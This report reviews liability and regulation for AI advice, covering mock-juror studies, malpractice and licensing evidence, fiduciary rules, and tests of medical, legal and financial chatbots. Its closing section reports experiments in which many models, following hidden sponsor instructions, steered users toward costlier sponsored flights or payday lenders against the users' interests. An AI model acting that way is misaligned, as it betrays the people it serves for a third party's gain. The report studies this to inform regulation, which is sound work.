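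These results suggest that rejecting unusual advice from AI gives doctors little or no legal protection, although legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from taking it. But a doctor who suspects that the AI is wrong to recommend standard treatment has a legal reason to follow the recommendation anyway. If jurors then excuse her, the patient may be left with only the hospital or the AI company to sue.

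Michael Bernstein and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge radiologists who had missed something on a scan, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, the radiologist overlooked bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description didn't mention AI. The share was 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the system had found it. When both had missed it and participants learned how often the system wrongly cleared scans, a third sided with the patient.

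*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues), the follow-up, used the version in which the AI had found the bleed. Among 282 participants, 74.7% sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's finding in view, compared with 52.9% if she had first read it without the AI and then again with it. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would protect her when the AI misses the bleed too.

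This is partly sensible, because a radiologist who overrules a correct warning had more help than one working alone, and reading a scan twice is more careful than reading it once. But the patient suffers the same injury from the same missed bleed in both versions of the follow-up study. A hospital could therefore reduce its liability by having radiologists read each scan twice, even if the second reading catches no more bleeds.

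### How mock jurors divide fault with an AI company

For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online and asked each to judge two of four invented cases. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using the AI and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

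About 36% of participants gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. They later dealt with that share in very different ways. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three participants began by giving the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. One later moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another spread it among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third gave the victim 25%, the user 45% and the company 30%, down from 40%.

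In 73% of the answers that blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. These answers are all a problem if the law should treat the AI's behaviour as the company's own, as it generally does with an employee's mistakes at work. If spreading the share proportionally is also acceptable, 27% of answers are still a problem. A judge might avoid much of this problem by telling jurors from the start that whatever the system did counts as the company's conduct.

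In one case involving advice, a man passed an AI-generated weight-loss plan to a friend with kidney problems, who followed it and was harmed, although the AI had recommended seeing a doctor. When the AI was excluded from consideration, participants gave the friend 64% of the fault on average. Many American states deny compensation to victims who bear more than half of the fault, so he would receive nothing there. However, the researchers deliberately wrote the case so that the company did not contribute to the harm. The result is therefore weak evidence about cases in which a company's product gives dangerous advice directly to the person it injures.

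Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors would adjust their findings to get a victim paid. They told some participants that a certain share of fault would bar the victim's claim or make the company liable for all the damages. Only 10 of 258 answers then crossed that threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not been told about it. This is mildly reassuring for companies that fear joint and several liability, since few participants seemed willing to invent fault to make the company pay.

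Other experiments suggest that people do hold developers responsible. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed the developer even when they thought the AI had played a leading part, and they blamed the user less when the story included a developer. They judged a developer that had never tested its system much like one that had ignored its test results for profit. A jury may therefore have little sympathy for a company that avoids testing so as not to create evidence.

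In a study by Lima and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. Doctors may expect to bear more of the blame themselves. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study, one psychiatrist thought that a psychiatrist who trusted a machine's assessment would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide. Others were unsure whether the doctor, the institution or the developer would be liable.

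### From vignettes to verdicts

These experiments are good at isolating causes, because when two groups read cases that differ by one sentence, that sentence explains any reliable difference in their answers. The experiments are much worse at predicting how often plaintiffs will win. Half to three-quarters of participants sided with the patient in most versions of the brain-bleed case, but patients won only 21% of the trials in Studdert and colleagues' 2006 sample, and 43% of the trials that involved an error. Only 15% of the claims in that sample reached a verdict.

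Mock jurors read a short description and answer alone, without expert witnesses or other jurors to persuade them. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants to assume that the doctor's decision had harmed the patient, so participants did not have to decide causation. People's views of AI are also changing quickly, Bernstein says in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, and the American ratings moved considerably between 2020 and 2023.

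Vignettes also leave out the company's internal documents. In *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) expect jurors in AI cases to see design discussions, test data and early drafts of safety warnings. Plaintiffs can use these to argue that the company knew people would trust its product and released it too soon. Real jurors might then be much harsher than participants who read one paragraph about a company. Juries in New Mexico and California have held Meta liable over the design of its products, according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026).

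### What a stored conversation can prove

Studdert and colleagues suggest that patients and their lawyers often can't tell what went wrong until a lawsuit gives them access to the evidence, which would explain many of the claims that turn out to involve no error. But someone injured by a chatbot's advice who has kept the conversation can show it to a doctor or lawyer before deciding whether to sue. That should lead to more valid claims and fewer baseless ones. Researchers could also do something like the Harvard study more cheaply, by having clinicians check a random sample of conversations.

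Having the full record doesn't always settle whether the advice was careless. In the 2006 study, pairs of reviewers with the same file agreed more closely about medication errors (kappa 0.76) than about missed or delayed diagnoses (0.42). A chatbot that recommends ten times the safe dose has made an obvious mistake, but experts may well disagree about whether it should have suspected a stroke from a user's description of dizziness, which is more like a question of diagnosis. The conversation also includes only the information the user typed, so the company can argue that she left out something important.

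Good evidence also does not make a small claim worth bringing, since insurers in the 2006 study spent an average of $52,521 defending each claim. The elderly and poor patients who seldom brought claims in Colorado would face much the same obstacles if a chatbot gave them bad advice.

Causation would remain the hardest part to prove, though the record of the conversation sometimes helps. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* describes a lawsuit against OpenAI in which the user had told ChatGPT that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital. This suggests that he was staying at home as the chatbot advised, but also that he had heard the opposite advice and ignored it. Medical evidence is still needed to show whether the advice caused an injury. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, treating doctors in *Winters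 v. OpenAI* attributed a blood clot in the lungs to prolonged immobility from following ChatGPT's advice.

With enough users, statistics could also help. Suppose 10,000 people receive the same bad answer about stopping diazepam and 60 of them have seizures, but only 20 would have had seizures after a good answer. The bad answer caused 40 of the 60 seizures, so it is more likely than not to have caused any particular one, which meets the usual standard of proof in a civil case. But if only 35 people have seizures, the answer caused 15 of them, or 43%. On this evidence alone, every claim would fail, even though the company had caused 15 seizures. To calculate either figure, someone would have to link the company's conversations to the users' medical records, which other organisations usually hold.

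## Studies of licensing and of fiduciary rules for financial advisers

A malpractice claim comes after an injury, if at all, while licensing and the duty of loyalty apply before one occurs. Economists have studied both of these rules with natural experiments like those on damage caps, mostly by comparing states that had a rule with states that didn't.

### Midwives before and after licensing

The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from American midwifery laws passed about a century ago. In 1900, American women usually gave birth at home with a single attendant, either a doctor or a midwife, and most states let anyone work as a midwife. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, studied the 22 states that introduced midwifery licences between 1900 and 1940. They found that the laws reduced deaths from pregnancy and childbirth by 7%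 to 8%. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War, so if licensing didn't change that share, deaths among their patients fell by about 18%.

Better hygiene doesn't seem to explain the result, because it should also have reduced deaths from tetanus, and from bacterial infections in people who hadn't just given birth. Neither fell when states began to license midwives. Maternal deaths weren't already falling unusually fast in those states before the laws, and the move towards hospital births didn't explain the result either.

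The requirements were often minimal. Mississippi, for example, set no exam and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence. In the states with the lightest rules, where a midwife could often qualify after basic instruction from a public health nurse, maternal deaths fell by about 5%. The estimated fall was larger where midwives had to graduate from a midwifery school, but the difference could be due to chance. The leading cause of maternal death was puerperal fever, an infection that attendants could carry on their hands, so simple lessons about washing and when to call a doctor probably explain much of the fall in deaths.

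Doctors had campaigned for these laws and blamed midwives for the fever, although studies at the time found that mothers died more often with doctors than with trained midwives. Economists are suspicious of licensing partly because professions have an interest in restricting their competitors.

### When a licence is worth its cost

Licensing helps most when clients can't judge quality and many practitioners have little training. Suppose a consultation is worth $150 to a client if the adviser is trained and $100 if not, and training adds $30 to the cost of each consultation. If clients can't tell who is trained, they pay every adviser the same, so an adviser who trains loses $30 per consultation and nobody trains. A law that requires training adds $50 of value to each consultation at a cost of $30.

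But the law leaves some people worse off. If the price rises from $80 to $110, someone with only $90 to spend can no longer buy even mediocre advice. The law also achieves little if clients can recognise good advisers, because they would pay those advisers more anyway.

This helps explain why stricter rules for professions that are already licensed seem to do much less than the midwifery laws did. Anderson and colleagues describe a study of US Air Force recruits, which found that those from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth, though basic dental care cost more in those states. Other researchers found that requiring doctors to supervise nurse-midwives didn't change birth weights or injuries to babies but led to more caesareans.

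A licence can also open a market by permitting work that the law otherwise discourages or forbids. Kiser studied births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20% to 30% when states began to license midwives who were not nurses. Kiser found little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies.

### What customers notice and what they pay

The drawbacks of licensing are easier to see in ordinary trades. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than a million requests on an American website where people hire professionals for jobs such as painting and home renovation. Professionals could upload proof of a licence, and the site displayed a badge after checking it, typically six days later. The delay was more or less random, so the researchers could compare the same professional just before and after the badge appeared.

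The licence badge made no detectable difference to a professional's chance of getting the job, but a first customer review raised it. In a separate survey of people who had recently paid for home improvements, fewer than 1% named licensing among their top three reasons for choosing a professional. States with stricter licensing rules had fewer bidders and higher prices, but customers there gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the site again. In the 2024 version of the paper, Farronato and colleagues add some evidence that customers treat reviews and licences as substitutes.

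Reviews work well for visible faults such as a badly painted wall, but a customer may give five stars to an electrician whose wiring causes a fire three years later. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that ratings don't capture hidden dangers and that their data might not reveal very rare but serious mistakes. Flaws in advice are often hidden too. A client can tell whether a pension adviser was friendly and clear but may not discover for decades that the advice was poor.

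Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, tried to add up the costs and benefits across occupations that only some states license. Dental assistants, for example, need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. Moving an occupation from no licensed workers to all licensed workers raised wages by 15% and reduced employment by 29%. Customers valued the licensed workers more, but only by enough to offset 80% of the rise in price. The workers' higher wages made up for only about 60% of the cost of the required training.

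Overall, licensing reduced the combined value that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12%, and workers bore about 70% of that loss. However, the method measures quality by what customers are willing to pay, so it undercounts the benefit of good training if customers fail to appreciate it. That is a serious limitation for professional advice, since clients' ignorance is the main reason for regulating it.

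Kleiner and Soltas say that their main results cannot be applied to doctors and lawyers, because every state licenses them. Extrapolating from the pattern across occupations, they estimate that licensing raises what customers would pay by 50% in occupations that need a licence everywhere, which would make those licences worthwhile. But this estimate relies heavily on the assumption that the pattern continues to hold for those occupations.

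### Nurses doing doctors' work

Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with postgraduate training, offer a more direct test of medical licensing. They diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which the law once reserved for doctors, and many US states now let them do so without a doctor's supervision.

Mary Mundinger and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned 1,316 patients in New York to primary care from either a nurse practitioner or a doctor. Six months later, the two groups were about equally healthy. Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that states that barred nurse practitioners from prescribing controlled drugs had no fewer infant deaths, but that routine child check-ups cost more there.

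David Chan and Yiqun Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, found a different result in emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which had begun to let nurse practitioners treat patients independently. Patients who arrived when more nurse practitioners were on duty were more likely to see one, which made their assignment close to random. On average, nurse practitioners used more resources than doctors and got worse results, and the extra cost was greater than the saving on their salaries.

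But performance varied more within each profession than between the two. Chan and Chen found that a randomly chosen nurse practitioner performed better than a randomly chosen doctor 38% of the time. Doctors' longer training seems to matter for difficult cases, but the licence is only a rough guide to how well a particular person will do the job.

### The shortage of legal help

In law, the main drawback of licensing is that people go without help. The Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money for legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them. These problems include evictions, debts and disputes over benefits. American rules on unauthorised practice generally stop non-lawyers from advising a tenant on how the law applies to her eviction, even if she can't afford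 a lawyer and the adviser knows housing law well.

Licensing can't explain the whole shortage. Many of these people couldn't afford a cheaper adviser either, and some don't realise their problem is legal. England lets people without a legal qualification give most kinds of legal advice, and many people there still get none.

Evidence from England suggests that non-lawyers can also do legal work well. *Contesting Professionalism* (Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, 2003) compared lawyers and non-lawyers who advised clients under government contracts, and found that specialising in an area of law predicted good work better than being a lawyer did. The non-lawyers worked for organisations that the government had already vetted, though, so the study doesn't show what would happen if anyone could set up as an adviser.

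### Advisers who earn more from worse products

Licensing can't do much about an adviser who knows which product is best and recommends another. Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar looked for this problem in *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012) by sending trained people, posing as clients, on 284 visits to financial advisers in the Boston area. Some described a sensible portfolio of low-fee index funds, which track a whole market. Others described one with too much money in a sector that had recently done well.

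Advisers often encouraged clients to chase recent returns and tried to move them out of index funds. They recommended actively managed funds, which charge higher fees, in nearly half of the visits and index funds in only 7.5%. The researchers knew what each client already owned, so they could see that advisers were making some good portfolios worse. But they couldn't tell from the visits whether the advisers were putting their own income first or sincerely preferred expensive funds.

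*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang, 2022) uses sales records to study variable annuities, which are insurance contracts that invest the buyer's savings and can later pay an income. Insurers pay brokers a commission on each sale, sometimes more than 10% of the buyer's investment, and tend to pay more for annuities that are worse for the buyer. Sales were about five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to buyers'.

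In 2016, the US Labor Department issued a rule that would hold brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement savings. Sales of high-expense variable annuities then fell by 52%, and brokers' recommendations became more responsive to cost. These changes are strong evidence that brokers and insurers took the rule seriously, but weaker evidence of how much savers gained, because some who no longer bought an expensive annuity may have bought something just as bad or saved less. Egan, Ge and Tang estimate from a model of the market that investors were better off overall.

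### Where the Labor Department rule stands

A federal appeals court struck down the Labor Department's 2016 fiduciary rule in 2018. The department tried again with its Retirement Security Rule in 2024, but two federal courts in Texas suspended it before it took effect and then vacated it in March 2026. The US Department of Labor (2026) removed the rule from the federal regulations on 18 March and restored a 1975 test for deciding who is a fiduciary.

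Under the 1975 test, someone paid for investment advice about a retirement plan is a fiduciary only if the advice meets five conditions. The adviser must recommend investments or advise on their value, and do so regularly. Both sides must understand that the advice will be a primary basis for investment decisions, and the adviser must tailor the advice to the particular plan or saver.

Suppose a woman retires with $400,000 in a 401(k), the usual American workplace pension account, and asks a broker whether to move it all into an annuity. This may be the largest financial decision of her life, but the broker usually won't be a fiduciary under the 1975 test, because a single conversation isn't regular advice. The 2024 rule would have extended fiduciary duty to such transfers. Bloomberg Government's *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks* reports that insurers and brokers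 must now rely largely on the 1975 test and a 2005 advisory opinion.

Daniel Aronowitz, who oversees retirement plans at the department, said that the 2024 rule wrongly treated brokers and insurance agents as fiduciaries when they had no relationship of trust and confidence with the saver. His argument fits some sales calls, but it is less convincing when a broker offers personal advice and the saver has no reason to see it as a sales pitch. AI companies could make the same argument about someone who asks a chatbot a single question about her pension.

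The department said in March that it had no current plans for a replacement. Almazora (2026), in *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries*, describes a November proposal, but it concerns environmental and social investing by people who are already fiduciaries of workplace plans. Brokers must still follow Regulation Best Interest and any similar state rules when they make recommendations to ordinary customers.

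### Advisers with and without the duty

Given what happened to the federal rules, the best way to study the duty itself is to compare states. Registered investment advisers are fiduciaries in every state, but courts impose a similar duty on brokers in only some. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025) used this difference to study sales of deferred annuities, which build up savings now and pay an income later. They compared brokers on either side of state borders, and used registered investment advisers in the same places to account for other differences between the states.

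The fiduciary duty raised the risk-adjusted return on the annuities that clients bought by 0.25 percentage points a year. If $100,000 grew at 4.25% a year instead of 4%, it would be worth almost $11,000 more after 20 years. But the duty also reduced the number of affected firms entering the market by 16%.

These two results raise the question of whether the duty made advisers give better advice or drove the worse ones out. In a hypothetical town with 12 advice firms of equal size, six sell annuities that return 4% a year and six sell annuities that return 3%, so the average return is 3.5%. The average rises to 3.75% if four of the worse firms close, or if all 12 stay open and the worse six switch to annuities that return 3.5%.

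These cases differ for clients, but a researcher who looked only at average returns couldn't tell them apart. When firms switch products, every client keeps an adviser and half get better advice. When firms close, a third of clients must find another adviser, and some may give up. Firms might also close for reasons unrelated to the quality of their advice, such as the cost of keeping extra records. Good firms could be as likely to close as bad ones, and perhaps more likely if bad advice is more profitable.

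Using an economic model of how firms enter the market and choose what to recommend, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that the duty raised firms' fixed costs and made poor advice more expensive to give. Both effects mattered, so the improvement did not come only from firms leaving. In simulations, making the duty stricter kept improving the advice. This result is encouraging for supporters of fiduciary rules, but the simulated duties are stricter than any a state has tried, and the returns are for people who bought an annuity, not for those who never found an adviser.

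Financial advisers caught in misconduct don't always leave the market. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) used regulators' records to follow about 1.2 million American advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a customer complaint that ended in a settlement or a sanction from a regulator. Those with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

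Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year, so almost three-quarters could still be advising clients a year later. The firms that hired them tended to employ other people with similar records. Misconduct was also more common in places with more elderly people and lower levels of education, where clients may be less likely to look an adviser up. All of these advisers were registered and had public records, so registration and disclosure alone don't do enough to remove bad advisers.

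### Advisers who follow their own bad advice

Some advisers give poor advice without being disloyal. Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, examined the investment records of more than 4,000 Canadian advisers and almost 500,000 of their clients. The advisers traded too often, chased returns and bought expensive funds, both for their clients and for themselves. Their own portfolios did about as badly as their clients', trailing comparable market investments by roughly 3% a year after fees.

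Most of the advisers apparently believed what they told their clients. They kept investing in the same way after they left the industry, when buying these funds could no longer help them convince clients.

These advisers already treated their clients' money as they treated their own, so a duty of loyalty can't correct their sincere mistakes. A duty of care could, but only if courts or regulators expected more than customary practice. Frakes and Jena identified the same reliance on customary practice as a problem with malpractice law.

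Conflicts of interest may still contribute to these mistakes indirectly. A firm that depends on commissions has a reason to hire people who are enthusiastic about expensive funds and to train them with material that praises those funds. Its advisers can then be sincere while the firm profits from their errors. A loyalty rule could address this problem by covering the firm's hiring, training and pay rather than only dishonesty by advisers.

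### What this suggests for AI

An AI company that takes money from a fund manager could train its assistant by rewarding recommendations that lead to sales. The assistant might then favour that manager's funds without any sign of a conflict in its instructions. The results on annuities suggest that a loyalty rule would do the most good where companies take such payments, and much less where they take no money from the businesses they recommend.

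An honest AI company could still give bad advice, as the Canadian advisers did. Much of what people have written about investing recommends chasing returns or choosing last year's best fund, and a model trained on it could repeat that advice to millions of people. An entry rule suits this problem better, because a regulator could test an assistant's answers before the public used it, regardless of who was paying the company.

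The effect of an entry rule would depend on how bad the worst products are. Midwifery licences worked because some midwives lacked basic training and mothers couldn't easily tell which ones. Chatbot users can't easily judge advice either. But the leading models were trained on medical textbooks, so a test of basic knowledge would hardly affect them. It might have more effect on cheap apps that run on outdated models, or on chatbot characters that pose as psychiatrists.

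A test for AI could also be better than a licence for people. A medical board can't watch a doctor treat 5,000 patients before it lets her practise, but a regulator could put 5,000 cases to an assistant in a day. The cases would need to be realistic and include confused questions that leave out important facts. Otherwise, companies would train their assistants to pass the test without making them more useful.

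Licensing reduces the number of human workers because each has to spend time and money on training. Approving AI systems needn't cause the same kind of shortage, because one approved system can serve everyone. But small companies might not be able to afford the approval process, as some brokerage firms apparently couldn't afford a fiduciary duty. A company might also keep offering an old model with known faults while it waited for approval of the new one.

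If a regulator bans an app for dangerous advice, another company can quickly offer the same model under a new name, much as dishonest advisers can find work at another firm. A useful register would therefore have to list the underlying model as well as the app, so that regulators could trace a fault to every product that uses the model.

The right pass mark would depend on what other help people can get. A system slightly worse than a good doctor may harm a patient who could have seen one the next day, while an equally competent system for housing law could help a tenant who can't get a lawyer.

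## Controlled tests of AI advice: competence and loyalty

A regulator setting a pass mark, or a court applying a standard of care, would need to know how good AI advice is. Researchers have tested AI's medical advice much more thoroughly than its legal or financial advice. They have also begun to test whether chatbots still put the user's interests first when a sponsor is paying.

### The Oxford study of chatbots and their users

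Bean and colleagues (2026), at the University of Oxford, gave 1,298 members of the British public short medical scenarios, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and where to go for help. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) recounts that the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios without a user, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Bean and colleagues found that chatbot users did no better than the control group at identifying conditions or choosing where to go for care.

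Many participants left out important symptoms, probably because they didn't know which ones mattered. The models often suggested several conditions, and participants picked the wrong one. Small differences in wording could reverse the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in much the same way, but one was told to get emergency help and the other to lie down in a dark room.

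Doctors ask questions when a patient's description is incomplete, and a doctor who explained away a sudden headache without asking any could easily be negligent. A professional standard would therefore require a chatbot to take a proper history as well as give the right answer. The models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and their makers have since released better ones. Newer models may ask better questions, but tests that supply all the facts can't show this, because the older models already got nearly full marks for diagnosis on such tests.

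### Emergency triage

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well it judged the urgency of care needed in 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going straight to an emergency department.

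That figure is based on only four cases of two conditions, severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test of strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other well-known emergencies, ChatGPT Health never recommended less urgent care than was needed. It was also too cautious in 65% of responses to people who could have stayed at home, usually suggesting a routine appointment.

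The test made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and didn't let it ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same cases on six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the original format, the models recommended too little urgency 17% of the time on the four emergency cases, and all of those errors came from one asthma case.

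When the models answered patient-style messages in ordinary prose, the rate rose to 50%. But all of those answers told the patient to get care the same day, which the graders put in the 24-to-48-hour category. A doctor rated 20 of 23 sampled prose answers as safe, and often disagreed with the original study about the right level of urgency. So 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, though several models do seem weak on asthma. Expert witnesses in a malpractice case could disagree about these answers in the same way.

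Ramaswamy and colleagues found a clearer defect in ChatGPT Health's response to suicidal users, who were supposed to see a banner with a crisis line. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that added normal results. Blood tests have no bearing on whether he needed a crisis line, so a court would hardly need expert testimony to recognize the fault.

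*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models in August 2026 on 50 cases in Chinese. The models chose the right level of care in 89% of 900 responses. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised all 25 emergencies in all three attempts, while Claude Opus 4.8 missed three of them at least once each. Two urologists judged 3.1% of all responses dangerous. No doctors answered the same questions, so the study can't show whether doctors would give dangerous answers less often. The companies that make these two models have since released stronger ones.

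Real patients don't always follow the advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 53% of the patients whom a triage tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. The studies in the review reported no serious harm caused by AI triage, but rates of under-triage, in which a tool rates a case as less urgent than it is, ranged from 2% to 17%.

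### AI that assists clinicians

AI advice might be safer if a professional checks it. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes with an OpenAI model and warns the clinicians of possible mistakes. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study that Penda ran with OpenAI, clinicians with access to the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

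A later trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), measured patients' outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the AI but was compatible with no effect. Clinicians with the AI recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, so, as with malpractice reform, changes in care were easier to detect than changes in patients' health.

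The same team had earlier reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, also with GPT-4o. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* that the AI made a harmful recommendation in 7.8% of visits, while reviewers found a safety concern in the clinicians' first notes in 37%. The comparison favors the AI, because the AI worked from notes the clinicians had already written and the reviewers asked different questions about each. But it shows why an AI's error rate is hard to interpret without the error rate of the people it assists.

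Clinicians did not reliably tell good advice from bad either. They adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 visits where the AI gave it. In the randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged that clinicians had wrongly followed or ignored 72% of them. These results weaken the case for Haupt's 2019 proposal to rely on the professional who uses the system, at least where clinicians are busy and have limited training.

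Results for doctors elsewhere are more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in an early trial. More recently, *First, do NOHARM* (2025) found that AI improved the performance of 101 American generalist doctors in a randomised study. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found significant invented content in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, Google's medical system, but made fewer errors overall when they used it.

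The NOHARM study also tested AI without a doctor. Following its recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Patients are less likely to notice a missing test than a strange prescription, so these errors may rarely lead to legal claims.

### Legal research and invented cases

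Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put about 200 legal questions to several AI systems in 2024. GPT-4 gave false information in 43% of its answers, compared with 17% for Lexis+ AI and 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, two products built for lawyers. These figures include not only invented cases, the best-known failure of AI in law, but also real cases cited for something they didn't decide, which can be harder to spot.

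Later systems outscored lawyers in a test of legal research. The testing company Vals AI, which reported the results in October 2025, gave about 200 questions to lawyers, ChatGPT and three specialist legal AI products. The lawyers, who couldn't use AI, scored 69% overall, while the AI systems scored between 74% and 78%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialist products but worse at citing suitable authorities.

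In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned AI tools to 127 law students for a series of legal tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview improved the students' work but led to more invented material. Vincent AI, which looks up real legal documents before it answers, also improved their work, which contained about as little invented material as work done without AI. A company that offers AI legal advice without such a search would therefore be leaving out a known precaution.

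These tests used clear questions and mostly measured work that a lawyer would check. A tenant facing eviction may leave out the date on her notice because she doesn't know it matters, so the advice she gets could be worse than the scores suggest, and she may not realize it. In *Objection Overruled!* (2025), Schneiders and colleagues found that people were more willing to act on ChatGPT's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source.

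### Advice that suits the investor

Financial advice can be accurate and still wrong for the client. A portfolio entirely in shares may suit someone of 30 but not someone who needs the money next year. In *Can ChatGPT Plan Your Retirement?*, Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross (2024) describe tailoring expertise to the client as one of the main problems AI has to solve, along with ethics and regulation. They also warn that a model can sound equally pleasant and convincing whether its advice is good or bad.

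In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) gave models standard economic games about risk, fairness and waiting for a reward. Most of the models did not behave consistently from one setting to another. This matters for suitability because an adviser whose attitude to risk depends on how the question is put may recommend different portfolios to two people in the same position.

Tests of actual recommendations are more favourable. *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (Fieberg et al., 2025) asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 invented investors. The level of risk they recommended generally reflected the investor's circumstances, and larger models did better. But *Biased Echoes* (Winder et al., 2025) found that chatbots' portfolios had higher fees than a broad index fund, were more concentrated in particular countries and industries, and chased recent trends. The Canadian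 advisers made some of the same mistakes with their own money.

The invented investors had clear preferences, unlike many real clients. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) had 64 people talk to an adviser built on a small Llama model. The adviser was good at finding out what people wanted but struggled when a person's wishes conflicted. Participants trusted an outgoing version of the adviser more, even though its advice was worse. Customer satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a company has met its duty of care.

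### What happens when a sponsor pays

A model can pass all these tests and still be disloyal, so a test of loyalty has to include a conflict of interest. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to include adverts in their answers lowered some test scores by only about 2%.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as assistants on a flight-booking site. Hidden instructions encouraged the models to favour sponsored airlines but didn't require it. The user could choose between a sponsored flight and a similar non-sponsored one at roughly half the price. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

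Most models recommended the expensive flight more often to users who seemed well off. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten newer or smaller open models and two older OpenAI models. With GPT-3.5, raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% had little effect, but raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points.

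In another experiment, a user in financial trouble asked for advice from a model that had instructions to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Wu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 almost never promoted them, while the other models they report on did so more than 60% of the time. The duty of loyalty would fall first on the company that wrote such instructions, but the difference between models suggests that developers can train a model to resist them.

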